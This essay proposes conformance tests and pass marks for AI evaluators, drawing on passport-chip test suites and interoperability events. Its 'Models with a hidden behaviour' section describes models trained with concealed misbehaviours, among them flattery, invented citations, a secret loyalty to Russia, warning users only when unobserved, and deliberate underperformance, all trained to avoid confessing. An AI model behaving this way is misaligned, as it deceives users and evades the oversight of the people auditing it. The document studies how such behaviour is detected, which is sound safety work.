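NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026) announces a newer draft, SP 2400-801, on measuring uplift, or how much a model improves a person's ability to do a task. (SI is short for super intelligence.) Uplift is among the subjects that the Network left out, so the draft could eventually supply requirements for another profile. NIST is taking comments until 22 February 2027. ANSI's *NIST Seeks Comments on New AI Evaluation Framework* (2026) describes a second newer NIST draft, which gives organisations a four-stage method for building their own evaluations instead of using "one-size-fits-all tests". A common suite could hardly prescribe the items in such an evaluation, but it could still check that the organisation went through the four stages and that its score follows from its data.

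Europe's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice uses firmer language, whatever its legal force. According to the Network's summary, Appendix 3 of the Code's safety and security chapter requires evaluations to demonstrate internal validity, external validity and reproducibility. Reproducibility is the most testable, once the test writers have set how closely a second team's result must match the first. Internal validity means that the result comes from the model and not from a fault in the set-up. It is partly testable, because a laboratory can plant faults and see if the evaluator finds them. External validity means that the result holds outside the test, and assessing it is a matter of judgement.

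AEF-1, from the AI Evaluator Forum, a group of independent evaluators, covers an outside evaluator's independence from the developer, access to the model and transparency. An auditor would check most of this by reading contracts and disclosures, and would not need a stand-in model. The ISO/IEC 42119 series, on testing AI systems, adopts the approach of ISO's general software testing standards, which mostly govern how a tester plans, designs and documents tests. Such standards are useful for checking an evaluator's procedure, but they do not determine whether two evaluators will get the same score.

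*What Twelve LLM Agent Benchmark Papers Disclose About Themselves* (Ghaderi, 2026) provides some evidence that clauses on reporting can become scored checks. Ghaderi turned them into five fields: the identity of the benchmark, the harness, the model's settings, the cost and a breakdown of failures. Ghaderi then wrote a codebook for doubtful cases and scored twelve well-known papers from 0 to 1. The eight papers on agent benchmarks averaged 0.38, and the four on older question-and-answer benchmarks averaged 0.66. None of the eight disclosed the cost of running the models, and none fully identified a packaged copy of the software environment, which another team would need to repeat the work exactly. One person did all the scoring in a single pass, so it is unclear whether a second scorer would have given the same marks. The audit also measured only disclosure, so a paper could score 1.0 and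 still be wrong.

The best place to start is probably the Network's clauses on records, separate item sets and scoring, with "should" changed to "shall". They are modest, ten governments have already endorsed them, and a laboratory could test them without deciding what makes a model safe.

### A worked example

One of those clauses is the rule on comparability. The Network says that the evaluation of outputs "should always be comparable", and that evaluators should use the same scoring criteria, rubrics and graders to achieve this. Written as a requirement, the rule might say that an evaluator comparing models on the same items shall apply the same rubric, grader and grader settings to every model's answers. The case below, invented for illustration, puts that requirement into ICAO's format. No standards body has published or adopted the case.

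| Field | Content |
|---|---|
| Test ID | SCORE_A_01 |
| Purpose | Verify that the evaluator gives identical answers identical marks, whichever model they come from, and uses one rubric and grader throughout |
| Version | 1.0 |
| Reference | The Network's best-practice document of July 2026, section C.1.1, "Comparability", first point, reworded as a requirement |
| Profile | COMPARE-PROG: the evaluator compares models and uses an ordinary program, not a language model, as the grader |
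| Preconditions | Two stand-ins are online, under the names of two models from the applicant's conformance statement. For each of 100 items, both return the same scripted text: 40 right answers, 40 wrong answers and 20 right answers in an unusual layout. The laboratory has a copy of the rubric and a note of the grader's version and settings. The harness is ready |
| Test scenario | 1. The evaluator runs all 100 items on the first stand-in. 2. The evaluator runs them on the second. 3. The laboratory compares the two sets of marks item by item. 4. The laboratory compares the rubric, grader version and settings in both logs with its own copy |
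| Expected result | The evaluator SHALL report the same mark for both stand-ins on each of the 100 items. Both logs SHALL show the rubric, grader version and settings that the laboratory has on file |

The 20 oddly laid-out answers are the main test of whether the evaluator grades both stand-ins the same way. A grading program usually has to find the final answer inside a longer text, and developers' models present it differently. One puts the number in a box, while another writes it out in a sentence. An evaluator who notices that the program is missing one model's answers may fix it for that model and forget the others. If the program recognised all 20 answers under the first name and none under the second, the evaluator would report 60 per cent for the first stand-in and 40 per cent for the second, although both had returned identical text.

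The test case does not prescribe the prompts, because the Network allows evaluators to adapt them when they want each model's best performance. The stand-in therefore has to recognise an item whatever wording surrounds it, much as ETSI's simulated passport had to handle any request from the reader. Searching the prompt for the item's text should usually be enough.

A grader that marked every answer wrong would pass, so the suite would need a companion case with known correct marks, like the positive cases for passport readers. The test also shows only that the evaluator can score consistently when a laboratory is watching. To check whether it scored consistently in a published comparison, the laboratory would have to repeat step 4 on that comparison's logs.

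ISO/IEC 9646 provides a third verdict, inconclusive, for runs where neither a pass nor a fail would be fair, such as when a stand-in goes offline halfway through. AI laboratories would need this verdict often because they depend on networks and other companies' servers.

The profile excludes language models as graders because requiring identical marks would be too strict for them. Suppose such a grader gives the wrong mark 1 per cent of the time, at random. On each item, the chance that its marks for the two stand-ins differ is 2 × 0.01 × 0.99, or 1.98 per cent. The chance that they agree on all 100 items is 0.9802¹⁰⁰, about 14 per cent, so an honest evaluator with a good grader would fail six times out of seven. A version for model graders would have to allow some disagreement, with a limit based on how much the grader varies when nothing is wrong.

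## Building reference samples and setting pass marks

The stand-ins in SCORE_A_01 work because the laboratory wrote their answers and so knows what marks they should get. They are examples of reference samples, which are objects with known properties, sometimes including a deliberate fault, that a laboratory uses to check whoever does the testing. ICAO has specified a large collection of reference samples for passports. AI researchers have built several kinds, mostly for other purposes, and each has a weakness that limits how strict a pass mark can be.

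### Erika Mustermann's passports

ICAO's reader tests start from six default passports, all in Erika Mustermann's name. One has no access control and one uses Basic Access Control. The other four use PACE, alone or with a feature that detects cloned chips.

Most of the other samples are a default passport with one stated fault. For example, a reader must reject a sample in which the check digit after the passport number is 5 instead of 4. ICAO also changed the last digit of that line, a check digit covering most of the line, from 4 to 1 to match the altered data, so the passport number's check digit is the only error. A reader must also reject a sample in which the file that should repeat the printed lines is empty, and one in which the chip's public key is invalid because it is a point that does not lie on the elliptic curve.

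After each change to the files, the laboratory has to recompute the hashes and sign the data again. Otherwise the signature would not match, and any reader that checks signatures would reject the passport even if it missed the planted fault.

The collection also has odd passports that a reader must accept. One gives the year and month of birth but no day, and another gives no first name. A third has a 0 where the default has a filler character. Doc 9303 allows either character, although the file is described as "wrong" in the test's purpose. Of the first 25 tests on the file that repeats the printed lines, 20 require the reader to reject the passport and five require it to accept. Those five matter to people who do not know their exact date of birth and would otherwise be stopped at the border. But all 25 belong to an optional profile, so not every reader has to take them.

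The chip tests use certificates as reference samples, because some chips release fingerprints only after the reader presents certificates showing that it has permission. ICAO specifies five sets. The first includes a regular certificate and 32 variants of it. One variant has no expiry date, another expires the day before it takes effect, and two have a date on the 32nd of the month. In another, the last byte of the signature is one too high.

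The valid dates in these sets are relative to the day the state's root certificate takes effect, and the laboratory sets the sample passport's internal date to that day before it begins. The samples therefore do not expire, unlike Erika's passport, which has a fixed expiry date. A state may issue millions of copies of one chip design, and ICAO justifies the effort by the "high impact if that design includes a widespread error or fault". A fault in a popular harness would similarly affect the score of every model tested with it.

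### Transcripts with agreed labels

The simplest AI counterpart is a file of recorded transcripts, each with the mark it should get. The laboratory gives the transcripts to a grader and compares the grader's marks with the correct ones. No model has to run, so every evaluator is tested on the same sample.

Sometimes a laboratory knows the right label because of how it made the transcript. In *What the Trace Shows and What the Label Says*, Adeniji, Shilpika and Papka (2026) gave AI agents arithmetic problems and a calculator that returned a wrong result in about 15 per cent of calls. Their software stored both the true and the false result, so they could check later which one the agent had used. They also replayed every recorded tool call in 10,881 transcripts to confirm that the software had planted the faults as intended. Anyone who makes reference samples with planted faults should run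 the same check.

Tests of the automatic detectors showed that they missed some of what agents did. In one transcript, the calculator returned 5 for 2 × 3, but the agent used 6 without comment and reached the right final answer. A detector that looked for repeated calculator calls recorded that the agent had not verified the result. That label was correct under the detector's rule, but someone who saw only the label might conclude that the agent had trusted a faulty tool. Another detector read "200-142-16" as containing the number −142 and so missed that the agent had reused a false 142. Both transcripts would make good reference samples for graders.

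Labels that need judgement are less dependable. When people reviewed the automatic labels, the verification labels were the least reliable, with a kappa of 0.29, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. A laboratory could hardly fail a grader for disagreeing with a label that people dispute. It could keep only the transcripts on which several people independently agree, but those will tend to be the easy ones, and a grader that handles them well may still make mistakes on the rest.

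### Frozen models

To check a harness, the laboratory needs something that responds to it. A frozen open-weight model is more realistic than a scripted stand-in, which can do only what somebody wrote into it. The model's parameters are a file that anyone can copy and compare with the original, and the developer cannot change the laboratory's copy. If the model is known to score 60 per cent and an evaluator gets 45, the evaluator needs to explain the difference. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science already recommends an informal version of this check, in which evaluators compare early results with published scores and investigate "substantial discrepancies", but it does not define "substantial".

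The main weakness is that only the parameters are frozen. The software and hardware that run them can change the score, as the comparisons of hosting companies showed. There is also no single correct score, because the result depends on the harness too. Epoch AI's *Terminal-Bench* page, for example, reports scores for combinations of a model and an agent tool, never for the model alone. Testers can use a frozen model to check whether two installations of one harness agree, but not to decide which of two different harnesses is right.

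### Tasks with a known outcome

For a task known to be solvable, the laboratory can submit a correct solution and see whether the evaluator's grader accepts it. Human graders need this check as well. In METR's *Many SWE-bench passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026), four maintainers of open-source projects reviewed code changes by AI models. METR also had them review the original human fixes, and their verdicts on those indicate how strict they were.

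It is surprisingly hard to assemble tasks that are definitely solvable. SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 programming problems from real projects. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) says the company created it partly because some tasks in the original set were impossible. Although people had screened all 500 tasks, Epoch AI found 85 that none of the five leading submissions could solve. It examined 40 of these by hand, judged 14 invalid, and estimated from that rate that about 6 per cent of the whole set was faulty. The other 26 were apparently just difficult, so a laboratory should not treat the lack of a solution so far as proof that a task is unsolvable.

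Buchanan, Linderman and Re, in *Benchmarks as Software*, found defects in 28 of the 89 tasks in version 2.0 of Terminal-Bench, which tests agents at a computer's command line. The defects included instructions that demanded too much and grading programs that checked too little. Tasks can also break after release when outside software they depend on changes. A laboratory should therefore rerun each task's known solution on its own machines before each round of tests. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* page reports results on the 484 of 500 problems that Epoch AI has validated on its own infrastructure.

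Automated auditors can help find bad tasks, but they miss some. According to *Who Guards the Benchmarks?* (2026), Gemini 3.0 Flash exactly identified 46 per cent of the known defects in a 50-task version of the BIXBench benchmark when it had only the task definitions. Five models together identified 83 per cent.

Deliberately impossible tasks have a different use. If an evaluator reports that a model solved one, either the model cheated or the grader is faulty. Confirming that a task is impossible is harder than showing it can be solved with a working solution, because no number of failed attempts is proof. The safest impossible tasks have two requirements that contradict each other, and a careful model may report the contradiction.

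### Models with a hidden behaviour

The closest thing to a forged passport is a model trained to misbehave in a known way. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) made such models from Llama 3.3 70B, an open-weight model. They chose 14 behaviours, such as flattering the user, inventing citations about AI safety, and favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions. They implanted each behaviour in two ways, with example conversations or with documents describing the behaviour, and then used two methods to train the models not to confess, which gives 14 × 2 × 2 = 56 models.

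They then had an AI investigator, based on Claude Haiku 4.5, question each model and make ten guesses about its hidden behaviour. An attempt counted as a success if any guess was right. With ordinary chat alone, the investigator succeeded in 35.5 per cent of attempts. The best additional tool, which has another model write many fragments of text for the target model to complete outside the chat format, raised this to 58.0 per cent. Some tools lowered the success rate. It fell to 22.3 per cent with one that adjusts the target model's internal activity to make it more honest.

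How a model acquired its behaviour mattered just as much. The average score over all tools was 51.3 per cent on models that had learned from documents and had the weaker training against confession, but 22.2 per cent on models that had learned from conversations and had the stronger training. A laboratory could therefore more than double an evaluator's score by choosing easier samples, so any pass mark has to specify which models it applies to.

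People have done better in at least one such exercise. Sheshadri and colleagues note that in an earlier study, three of four human teams found a hidden objective. In another study, access to outputs alone was not enough to identify models that deliberately underperformed.

Sheshadri and colleagues acknowledge two weaknesses of these models as reference samples. Narrow training of this kind leaves traces, so the planted behaviour may be easier to find than one that develops by accident. The original model also had quirks, so an evaluator may get no credit for reporting a real problem that nobody planted.

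A reference sample may also fail to show the behaviour it was built to show. Kane, Jiao and colleagues (2026), in *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning*, screened 13 AuditBench models that use a smaller base model, Qwen3-14B. To qualify, a model had to show its documented behaviour in more than half of its responses to prompts meant to trigger it. It also had to do so more often than the unmodified Qwen, with the lower end of the 95 per cent confidence interval for the difference above 20 points. Seven models qualified, so an evaluator that found nothing in one of the other six might have been right. Those six included the flattering model and the one with a secret loyalty to Russia.

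Kane and colleagues also built five pairs of models, each with a different hidden behaviour, that work much like ICAO's pairs of default and defective passports. In one pair, the first model warns users about obvious dangers unless its instructions suggest that nobody will review the answer, while its partner always warns them. Ten prompting attacks failed to distinguish the partners, but brief further training succeeded, because the model with the hidden behaviour learned it faster from examples when only a small part of its parameters could change. Kane and colleagues did not compare this method with others in a realistic audit, so it is too early to require it of evaluators, but the harmless partners could already serve as the positive cases in a conformance suite.

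### Why an AI result is an estimate

A chip normally gives the same kind of response each time it receives the same command, so one run is usually enough for a verdict, and it is reasonable to require a pass on every applicable test. An AI score is an estimate, because the model might answer differently next time and the evaluator chose some of many possible items.

In metrology, repeatability is how closely results agree when one laboratory repeats a test under the same conditions, and reproducibility is how closely they agree when another laboratory does the test with its own staff and equipment. Accepting foreign results depends on reproducibility, which can't be much better than repeatability.

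Repeated runs of the same AI evaluation can already give different scores. In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus collected 60,000 agent runs on SWE-bench Verified, using three models and two harnesses. The score for the same set-up varied by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points depending on which run they picked, and the standard deviation was above 1.5 points even with the randomness setting at zero. For one model that Adeniji and colleagues tested at that setting, identical reruns changed whether the answer was correct on 8 per cent of the questions.

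Many more things can differ between laboratories. Epoch AI's *Why benchmarking is hard* divides them into the set-up, including the prompt and the scoring method, and access to the model. It concludes that any two scores on one benchmark are hard to compare. The Decoder, a technology news site, reported some of Epoch AI's measurements. The Center for AI Safety's *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro* compares a plain command-line harness with Codex, OpenAI's own harness. Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* varies only the computing resources available to the agent.

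| What changed | Test | Effect on the score of an unchanged model | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Configuration of the run | Not an agent benchmark | Between 74 and 80 per cent | The Decoder |
| Harness | SWE-bench Verified | Up to 11 points for GPT-5 and 15 for Kimi K2 Thinking | The Decoder |
| Harness | SWE-bench Pro | GPT-5.4: 50.5 to 54.7 per cent; GPT-5.4-mini: 38.3 to 50.7; GPT-5.4-nano: 37.4 to 52.1 | Center for AI Safety |
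| Hardware limits | Terminal-Bench 2.0 | 6 points between the most and the least generous | Anthropic |
| Repairs to faulty tasks and grading programs | Terminal-Bench 2.0 and 2.1 | Up to 12 points | Buchanan and colleagues |
| Finding the answer in the text | Chemistry questions | About 2 points for Llama 3.1 70B, which gave 17 of 840 answers correctly but not on the required line | Adeniji and colleagues |

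Changing the harness raised the largest GPT-5.4 model's score by 4 points and nano's by almost 15, so a laboratory cannot correct for the harness by adding the same number to every score. Rankings can be more stable than scores. When Buchanan and colleagues repaired Terminal-Bench, the order of the 19 agents hardly changed (a rank correlation of 0.958). This is more reassuring for a customer who wants the best agent than for a regulator whose rule takes effect at a fixed score.

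Some of this variation is avoidable. Terminal-Bench's maintainers used Anthropic's method to set the limits for version 4.0. They ran the tasks with plenty of time, processing power and memory, then chose limits that did not affect the final result. They report fewer timeouts and errors. A conformance suite could prescribe limits found this way and let evaluators provide more.

### How many runs and how many items

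Whatever variation is left has to go into the pass mark, and four calculations show how much data that takes.

Suppose a model does something dangerous in 2 per cent of runs, and the runs are independent. The chance of seeing the behaviour at least once in n runs is 1 − 0.98ⁿ, so an evaluator needs 149 runs to have a 95 per cent chance of seeing it. With 50 runs, the chance is only 64 per cent. Reference models should therefore show their planted behaviour often. At a rate of 50 per cent, five runs give a 97 per cent chance of seeing it, but only if the evaluator has found the right kind of prompt.

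**A difference between two laboratories.** Let each laboratory test the same model on its own random sample of 500 items, with a score near 60 per cent. The standard error of the difference between their scores is

√(2 × 0.6 × 0.4 / 500) = 0.031, or 3.1 points.

Chance alone will produce a gap of more than 6 points about one time in twenty. If the laboratories follow the Network's starting point and keep only 20 to 30 per cent of the 500 items for the reported score, the standard error rises to between 5.7 and 6.9 points.

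An equivalence test can show that two laboratories agree. The laboratories first choose a margin, say 5 points, and then have to show that the true difference between their scores is smaller. In practice, the whole 90 per cent confidence interval for the difference must lie between −5 and +5. The lack of a statistically significant difference is not enough to show agreement, because even a large difference may not be significant when the samples are small. With 50 items each, the standard error of the difference is almost 10 points, so a gap of 15 points would count as agreement under that rule.

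Suppose there is really no difference, and the laboratories want an 80 per cent chance of showing this while accepting a 5 per cent risk of declaring agreement when the true gap is 5 points. With independent samples, each needs

n = (1.645 + 1.282)² × 2 × 0.6 × 0.4 / 0.05² ≈ 1,645 items.

The 1.645 comes from the 5 per cent risk. The 1.282 comes from the 20 per cent chance of missing true agreement, split equally between the two ends of the margin. (That the answer looks like 1.645 is a coincidence.)

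Few safety evaluations have 1,645 items. Sharing items between the two laboratories reduces the number needed, because an item that is hard for one laboratory's copy of the model is usually hard for the other's, and that part of the variation cancels out. In the formula, 2 × 0.6 × 0.4, or 0.48, is then replaced by d, the share of items on which the laboratories record different marks. If the marks differ on 20 per cent of the items, about 685 shared items are enough. If they differ on 8 per cent, as in the reruns by Adeniji and colleagues, about 275 are enough. With 500 shared items, the laboratories can disagree on up to about 15 per cent. With Terminal-Bench's 89 tasks and one attempt at each, they could disagree on only two tasks.

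The saving from shared items comes with drawbacks. Agreement on these items shows only that the laboratories measure them alike, and a badly written set could lead both to the same error. Each laboratory also has to hold the other's items, which is awkward if they are secret.

Passport suites contain hundreds of cases. Suppose an AI suite has 300 independent tests, each of which wrongly fails a sound evaluator 1 per cent of the time. A sound evaluator would pass them all with probability 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 4.9 per cent, so about nineteen in twenty sound evaluators would be refused a certificate. For 95 per cent of them to pass, each test could wrongly fail only about one in 5,800. In reality some errors would occur together, so the pass rate would probably be higher than 4.9 per cent, but still too low.

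### Where to set the pass mark

The suite should contain as many exact tests as possible, meaning tests with definite answers. Such tests can check whether two lists of items overlap, whether the log includes the model version and whether the evaluator calculated pass@5 correctly from scripted answers. An evaluator should have to pass all of them, as a passport chip does. If a sound evaluator fails one even 1 per cent of the time, the test needs repair.

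The suite should contain few statistical tests, each with a large sample and a margin published in advance. For example, if the test uses a frozen model and a margin of 5 points either side of the reference score, an evaluator passes if its confidence interval for the difference runs from −1 to +4, and fails if it runs from +6 to +11. An interval from +2 to +7 is inconclusive, and the evaluator should run more items. In that last case, a simple cut-off at 5 points would force a verdict that the data do not support. The margin should also reflect how much the reference itself varies. Moonshot's vendor test, which sets its pass mark slightly below the average of the company's own service, is a rough precedent.

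In the example with 300 tests, if an evaluator fails a test only when it fails twice in a row, the false failure rate drops from 1 in 100 to 1 in 10,000, and 97 per cent of sound evaluators pass everything. However, the repeat also raises the chance that a faulty evaluator passes a test it fails half the time, to 75 per cent. The number of repeats must be fixed beforehand, or applicants could keep retrying until they pass. The suite could instead allow up to six failures in 300, which also lets through about 97 per cent of sound evaluators. It would then need a list of tests that no evaluator may fail, because all six failures could be failures to notice a dangerous behaviour.

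Hidden behaviours need their own pass mark, and it should require evaluators to find a minimum number of them. On present evidence, no evaluator would find them all, since even the best tool in AuditBench succeeded in only 58 per cent of attempts. Suppose the laboratory wants to pass evaluators as good as that tool and fail those no better than ordinary chat, which succeeded in 35.5 per cent. With ten models and a pass mark of five, about 80 per cent of the good evaluators would pass, but so would 26 per cent of the poor ones. With 56 models and a pass mark of 27, the figures are about 95 per cent and under 4 per cent. These calculations assume that every model is equally hard, which is not true of AuditBench's models. The laboratory would also have to limit the number of guesses, because an evaluator with ten guesses per model could guess flattery for every model and still have nine guesses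 left for each.

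## Checking laboratories against one another

A pass mark is fair only if every laboratory that applies it would reach the same verdict on the same product. Passport engineers check this at interoperability events, where states and manufacturers bring their passports and readers for a few days. Laboratories run conformance tests on the passports, and a crossover test pairs every passport with every reader. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science has held joint exercises since 2024, but their design reveals less about how much laboratories differ.

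### Why events combine two kinds of test

In an early trial of passport chips in Morgantown, West Virginia, NIST spent three days testing different vendors' chips and readers together for the Department of Homeland Security. American City & County's *Tests Reveal E-Passport Security Flaw* calls the outcome "a terrible muddle". The vendors then tried to resolve their different interpretations of ICAO's specification at a second round in Sydney.

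Holger Funke, a test engineer who writes the blog Protocolbench, compared crossover and conformance tests in a post he prepared with Guido Frank of BSI. The work in a crossover test grows steeply, because each new reader has to try every passport and each new version of a product requires another round. At an event in Ispra in 2017, 39 passports and 16 readers made 624 possible pairings. A laboratory with a conformance suite can test each product by itself, so Funke and Frank concluded that only conformance testing remains practical as the number of products grows. Crossover tests also reveal little about how a reader handles a defective passport, since participants bring products that are supposed to work.

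However, a conformance suite tests only for faults its writers thought of. A crossover test can expose others, including faults that arise when two organisations' specifications interact.

### Madrid, 2014

In June 2014 ICAO and the European Commission held an event in Madrid, six months before the European Union began to require PACE, the newer access method, in travel documents. Under the procedure in ICAO (2014), each participant who brought passports could enter one or two sets of five identically configured samples. They also handed over a memory stick with the text of the printed lines, the country's signing certificate and a list of the PACE algorithms the chip supported. If the chip restricted access to fingerprints, they had to add certificates and a private key for a test reader.

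The organisers first read every sample in an ordinary inspection to check that it worked at all. Over the next two and a half days, every reader vendor had to read at least one sample from each set, while the laboratories ran the PACE part of ICAO's chip tests. Manufacturers received their own results, and everyone else saw only anonymous totals. This probably made it easier to bring unfinished products, as some participants did.

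The figures for Madrid and the next two events come from Funke's blog rather than an official report. Funke took part in the testing, so he saw the results firsthand but was not a neutral observer. He wrote mostly about the conformance tests.

According to Protocolbench's *Results SAC Interoperability Test in Madrid 2014* (2014), three laboratories ran 21,282 test cases on 52 samples, and nearly 3 per cent of the cases failed. The failures were very unevenly spread.

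| Failed test cases | Samples |
|---|---|
| None | 5 |
| 1 | 7 |
| 2 to 4 | 27 |
| 5 to 20 | 5 |
| More than 20 | 8 |

Each sample went through about 400 test cases across all the laboratories, so a 97 per cent pass rate meant an average of about twelve failures per sample. If a certificate required a pass on every applicable test, only five of the 52 samples would have earned one. The average is well above the typical sample's two to four failures because the eight worst samples caused well over half of the roughly 600 failures. According to the table, the other 44 samples had at most 215 in total. An AI evaluator's results should therefore name the tests it failed.

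Some failures at Madrid were not clearly caused by the chip. Manufacturers had interpreted the standard differently on several points, such as the padding in two of the files. Certificates for some of the fingerprint tests were missing or unusable. Some laboratories used version 2.01 of ICAO's test document and others used 2.06, although ICAO had announced version 2.01 before the event. A chip could therefore fail at one laboratory and pass at another without behaving differently.

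### London, 2016, and the missed certificate

Protocolbench's *First results of eMRTD Interoperability Test 2016* (2016) describes the next event, in London. Seventeen providers brought 27 passport samples, and twelve vendors brought readers. Two laboratories ran 8,502 test cases. The samples passed 98 per cent of the relevant ones, and the laboratories' results were fairly consistent with each other. (Secunet, the company that organised the event, later put a final report on the event's website for registered visitors.)

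The readers did much worse. During the preparations, somebody had distributed a wrong certificate for a country's central signing authority. A reader using it to verify a passport could not have completed the chain of signatures and should have reported a failure. About half of the readers reported none, so they were evidently not performing passive authentication, the minimum check, correctly. Half may be only six or so products, but Uwe Seidel of Germany's federal criminal police said at the conference that the figure matched conditions at real borders.

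The conformance tests in London could not have exposed this, because the laboratories ran them only on passports. The wrong certificate served as a reference sample with a known fault, whether or not anyone intended it. A similar test would be easy to set up for AI evaluators. A laboratory could supply an answer key from a different version of the test items and see whether the evaluator reports a mismatch or just a low score.

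The crossover test also exposed a problem with using two protocols together. Before a reader may copy fingerprints, it has to open a protected session, check that the chip is not a clone and then prove its own permission through Terminal Authentication. Terminal Authentication worked after ordinary PACE and a separate clone check, but caused problems with PACE-CAM, a newer variant that opens the session and checks for clones in one procedure. Funke suspected that the problems arose because ICAO specifies PACE-CAM while BSI specifies Terminal Authentication. A reader could handle each protocol correctly by itself and still have trouble when one followed the other. AI evaluations also combine components from different organisations, for example when one organisation's harness calls tools through another's protocol, and a suite should test these components together.

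The test case LDS_K_2 caused more failures than any other conformance test. It checks how the chip encodes a public key that readers need to detect clones. When many manufacturers fail the same test, the cause may be an unclear requirement rather than faulty products. Funke wrote that Doc 9303 needed to be clarified first, and then the test document.

### Ispra, 2017, and differences between laboratories

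The European Commission's event at its research centre in Ispra, Italy, had better results. Protocolbench's *First results of eMRTD Interoperability Test 2017 in Ispra* (2017) reports that 155 of 18,135 test cases failed, or 0.86 per cent. Only 11,718 of those cases applied to the chip being tested, which makes the failure rate 1.3 per cent. Funke saw a real improvement since Madrid and London. Some of it may come from differences in the samples, since the organisers had set aside three of the original 42 before the main tests. Tests of the data that passport offices write to the chip failed in 4.5 per cent of applicable cases, compared with 1.1 per cent for tests of how the chip handles commands.

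Three laboratories took part and disagreed on some cases. Some passports carry a card access number, a short printed code that a reader can use instead of the two printed lines. When a chip had no such number, one laboratory recorded a failure and another marked the test as not applicable. Both observed the same chip correctly but had different rules for missing data, much as AI evaluators have different rules for refusals.

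The working group based version 2.11 of the chip tests partly on what it learned from the Ispra event, according to Protocolbench, and included tests that it had moved over from BSI's guideline.

### Later events with known answers

Doc 9303's new format for the facial photograph prompted the next events for which figures are available. ICAO describes the format as the most significant change for states since passports first had chips. Passport readers had to be able to decode it by early 2026, and states have until 2030 to start using it.

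For the event in Sydney in October 2024, the organisers published a set of correctly encoded files in advance. They also built a reference reader to check the passports and reference passports to check the readers (Rajeshkumar, 2024, *ISO Updates*). Of the 31 passport samples, 16 were correct, but nine of those contained the published files and three more had the same data with a different photograph. Only four of the 31 samples, or 13 per cent, contained data that a manufacturer had encoded correctly from scratch. Publishing a reference sample helps people find their mistakes, but it also lets them copy the sample instead of encoding their own data.

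Readers displayed the photograph in 79 per cent of attempts with correct passports. The figure fell to 54 per cent when the passport had an extra field of the kind a future version might add. One reader could handle an extra field for hair colour but not one for eye colour, and another displayed every photograph but reported errors in correct data. Both figures were 95 per cent at the next event, in Singapore four months later (Rajeshkumar, 2025, *Updates to Doc 9303*).

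The organisers also presented passports with deliberate encoding errors. Such passports exist outside laboratories too. A pilot project in Finland found 13 defects in a month. The organisers wanted the reader to warn the officer and still display the photograph. In Sydney, readers did both in four of 48 attempts (8 per cent) and displayed the photograph without a warning in another 16 (33 per cent). In Singapore the shares were 16 and 46 per cent.

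It was hard to blame the vendors, because ICAO's tests required a reader to fail a passport with an encoding error, the event's organisers wanted the reader to carry on, and Doc 9303 did not settle the matter. ICAO plans to add requirements for readers that will cover how they should handle a defective passport. A third event took place in Montréal in November 2025, and its organisers reserved the first day for basic checks and for sessions in which participants could find faults together.

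The official record of these events appears to contain two errors. ICAO reports that 25 per cent of the samples in Sydney and 82 per cent of those in Singapore were correctly encoded. In Rajeshkumar's slides, those shares are 52 and 86 per cent, and ICAO's numbers are the shares of the correct samples that manufacturers had encoded from scratch. ICAO also gives 37 per cent as the success rate in Sydney's tests with defective passports, although 20 of 48 is about 42 per cent. Somebody seems to have read the count of four successes as 4 per cent and added it to the 33 per cent that displayed the photograph without a warning. A laboratory could catch errors like the second by recalculating every percentage in an evaluation record from its counts.

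### The Network's joint exercises

*Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (2026) analysed three joint exercises by the Network and found no later ones. The American, British and Singaporean institutes ran the pilot in November 2024. According to the UK AI Security Institute's *International joint testing exercise*, one lesson from the Network's early exercises was that small changes in method can have a large effect on the results.

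For the second exercise, in February 2025, members agreed on the cybersecurity test prompts beforehand and used a single harness, Inspect. The International Network of AI Safety Institutes' *Improving Methodologies for AI Model Evaluations Across Global Languages* (2025) credits this with saving time that members might otherwise have spent reconciling their logs and interpretations. The third exercise, in July 2025, tested agents. The Network published both exercises in two strands.

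| Strand | Models under test | Material | Who ran the models |
|---|---|---|---|
| February 2025: safeguards in ten languages | Mistral Large and Gemma 2 (27B) | Up to 699 prompts per language on privacy, crime, intellectual property and attempts to override safeguards | Singapore; Australia and Japan each repeated one language |
| February 2025: cybersecurity | Mistral Large | Cybench, with 40 tasks, and a French benchmark with 13,000 prompts; ten attempts at each | Britain |
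| July 2025: leaks of sensitive information and fraud, in nine languages | Two unnamed models | 156 tasks per language | Singapore; France and Korea ran variations |
| July 2025: cybersecurity agents | Two unnamed open models | Cybench and Intercode; ten attempts at each task | Britain, Australia and the EU AI Office |

*Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) reports the results on safeguards. Human annotators found an average of 85.1 per cent of one model's answers acceptable and 73.7 per cent of the other's, and answers in other languages were usually slightly worse than those in English. A third model also graded the answers. It disagreed with the annotators on 18.9 per cent of the Japanese answers and 15.0 per cent of the Telugu ones, and the disagreement rate was above 5 per cent in six of the ten languages. The most common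 disagreement was over answers that began with a warning and then gave the harmful information anyway, which the grader accepted because of the warning.

Sometimes the right mark depended on the country. Canadian annotators reviewed the Cantonese answers under Canadian law, and copyright in T. S. Eliot's *The Waste Land* had expired there in 2016. A prompt that treated use of the poem as an infringement therefore no longer tested for misuse. Passport tests avoid this problem because the same rule determines whether a check digit is correct in every country. An AI suite would have to state which law applies or leave such items out.

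Only a small part of this exercise resembled a comparison of laboratories. Australia repeated the Mandarin tests and Japan repeated the Japanese ones, with the same settings but slightly different computing environments. The institutes also compared three runs in English and two in Japanese and considered them "sufficiently consistent". If they had agreed beforehand on an acceptable margin of difference, as in an equivalence test, outsiders could have checked that judgement.

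Grading models and human annotators disagreed more when the models being tested acted as agents. *Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) used two grading models. One disagreed with the annotators on 15 to 36 per cent of the tasks, depending on the language, and the other on 23 to 41 per cent. In some tasks the agent began to carry out a malicious request and then stopped to ask a question. The annotators failed it because it had partly complied, while some graders passed it because it had not finished.

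The annotators sometimes disagreed with one another too, for example over whether an agent may send personal data to a doctor without anonymising it. Some considered a run harmful when others did not, and some were much more willing than others to mark a task as impossible to assess. The grading models could not mark a task this way because their instructions did not include that option.

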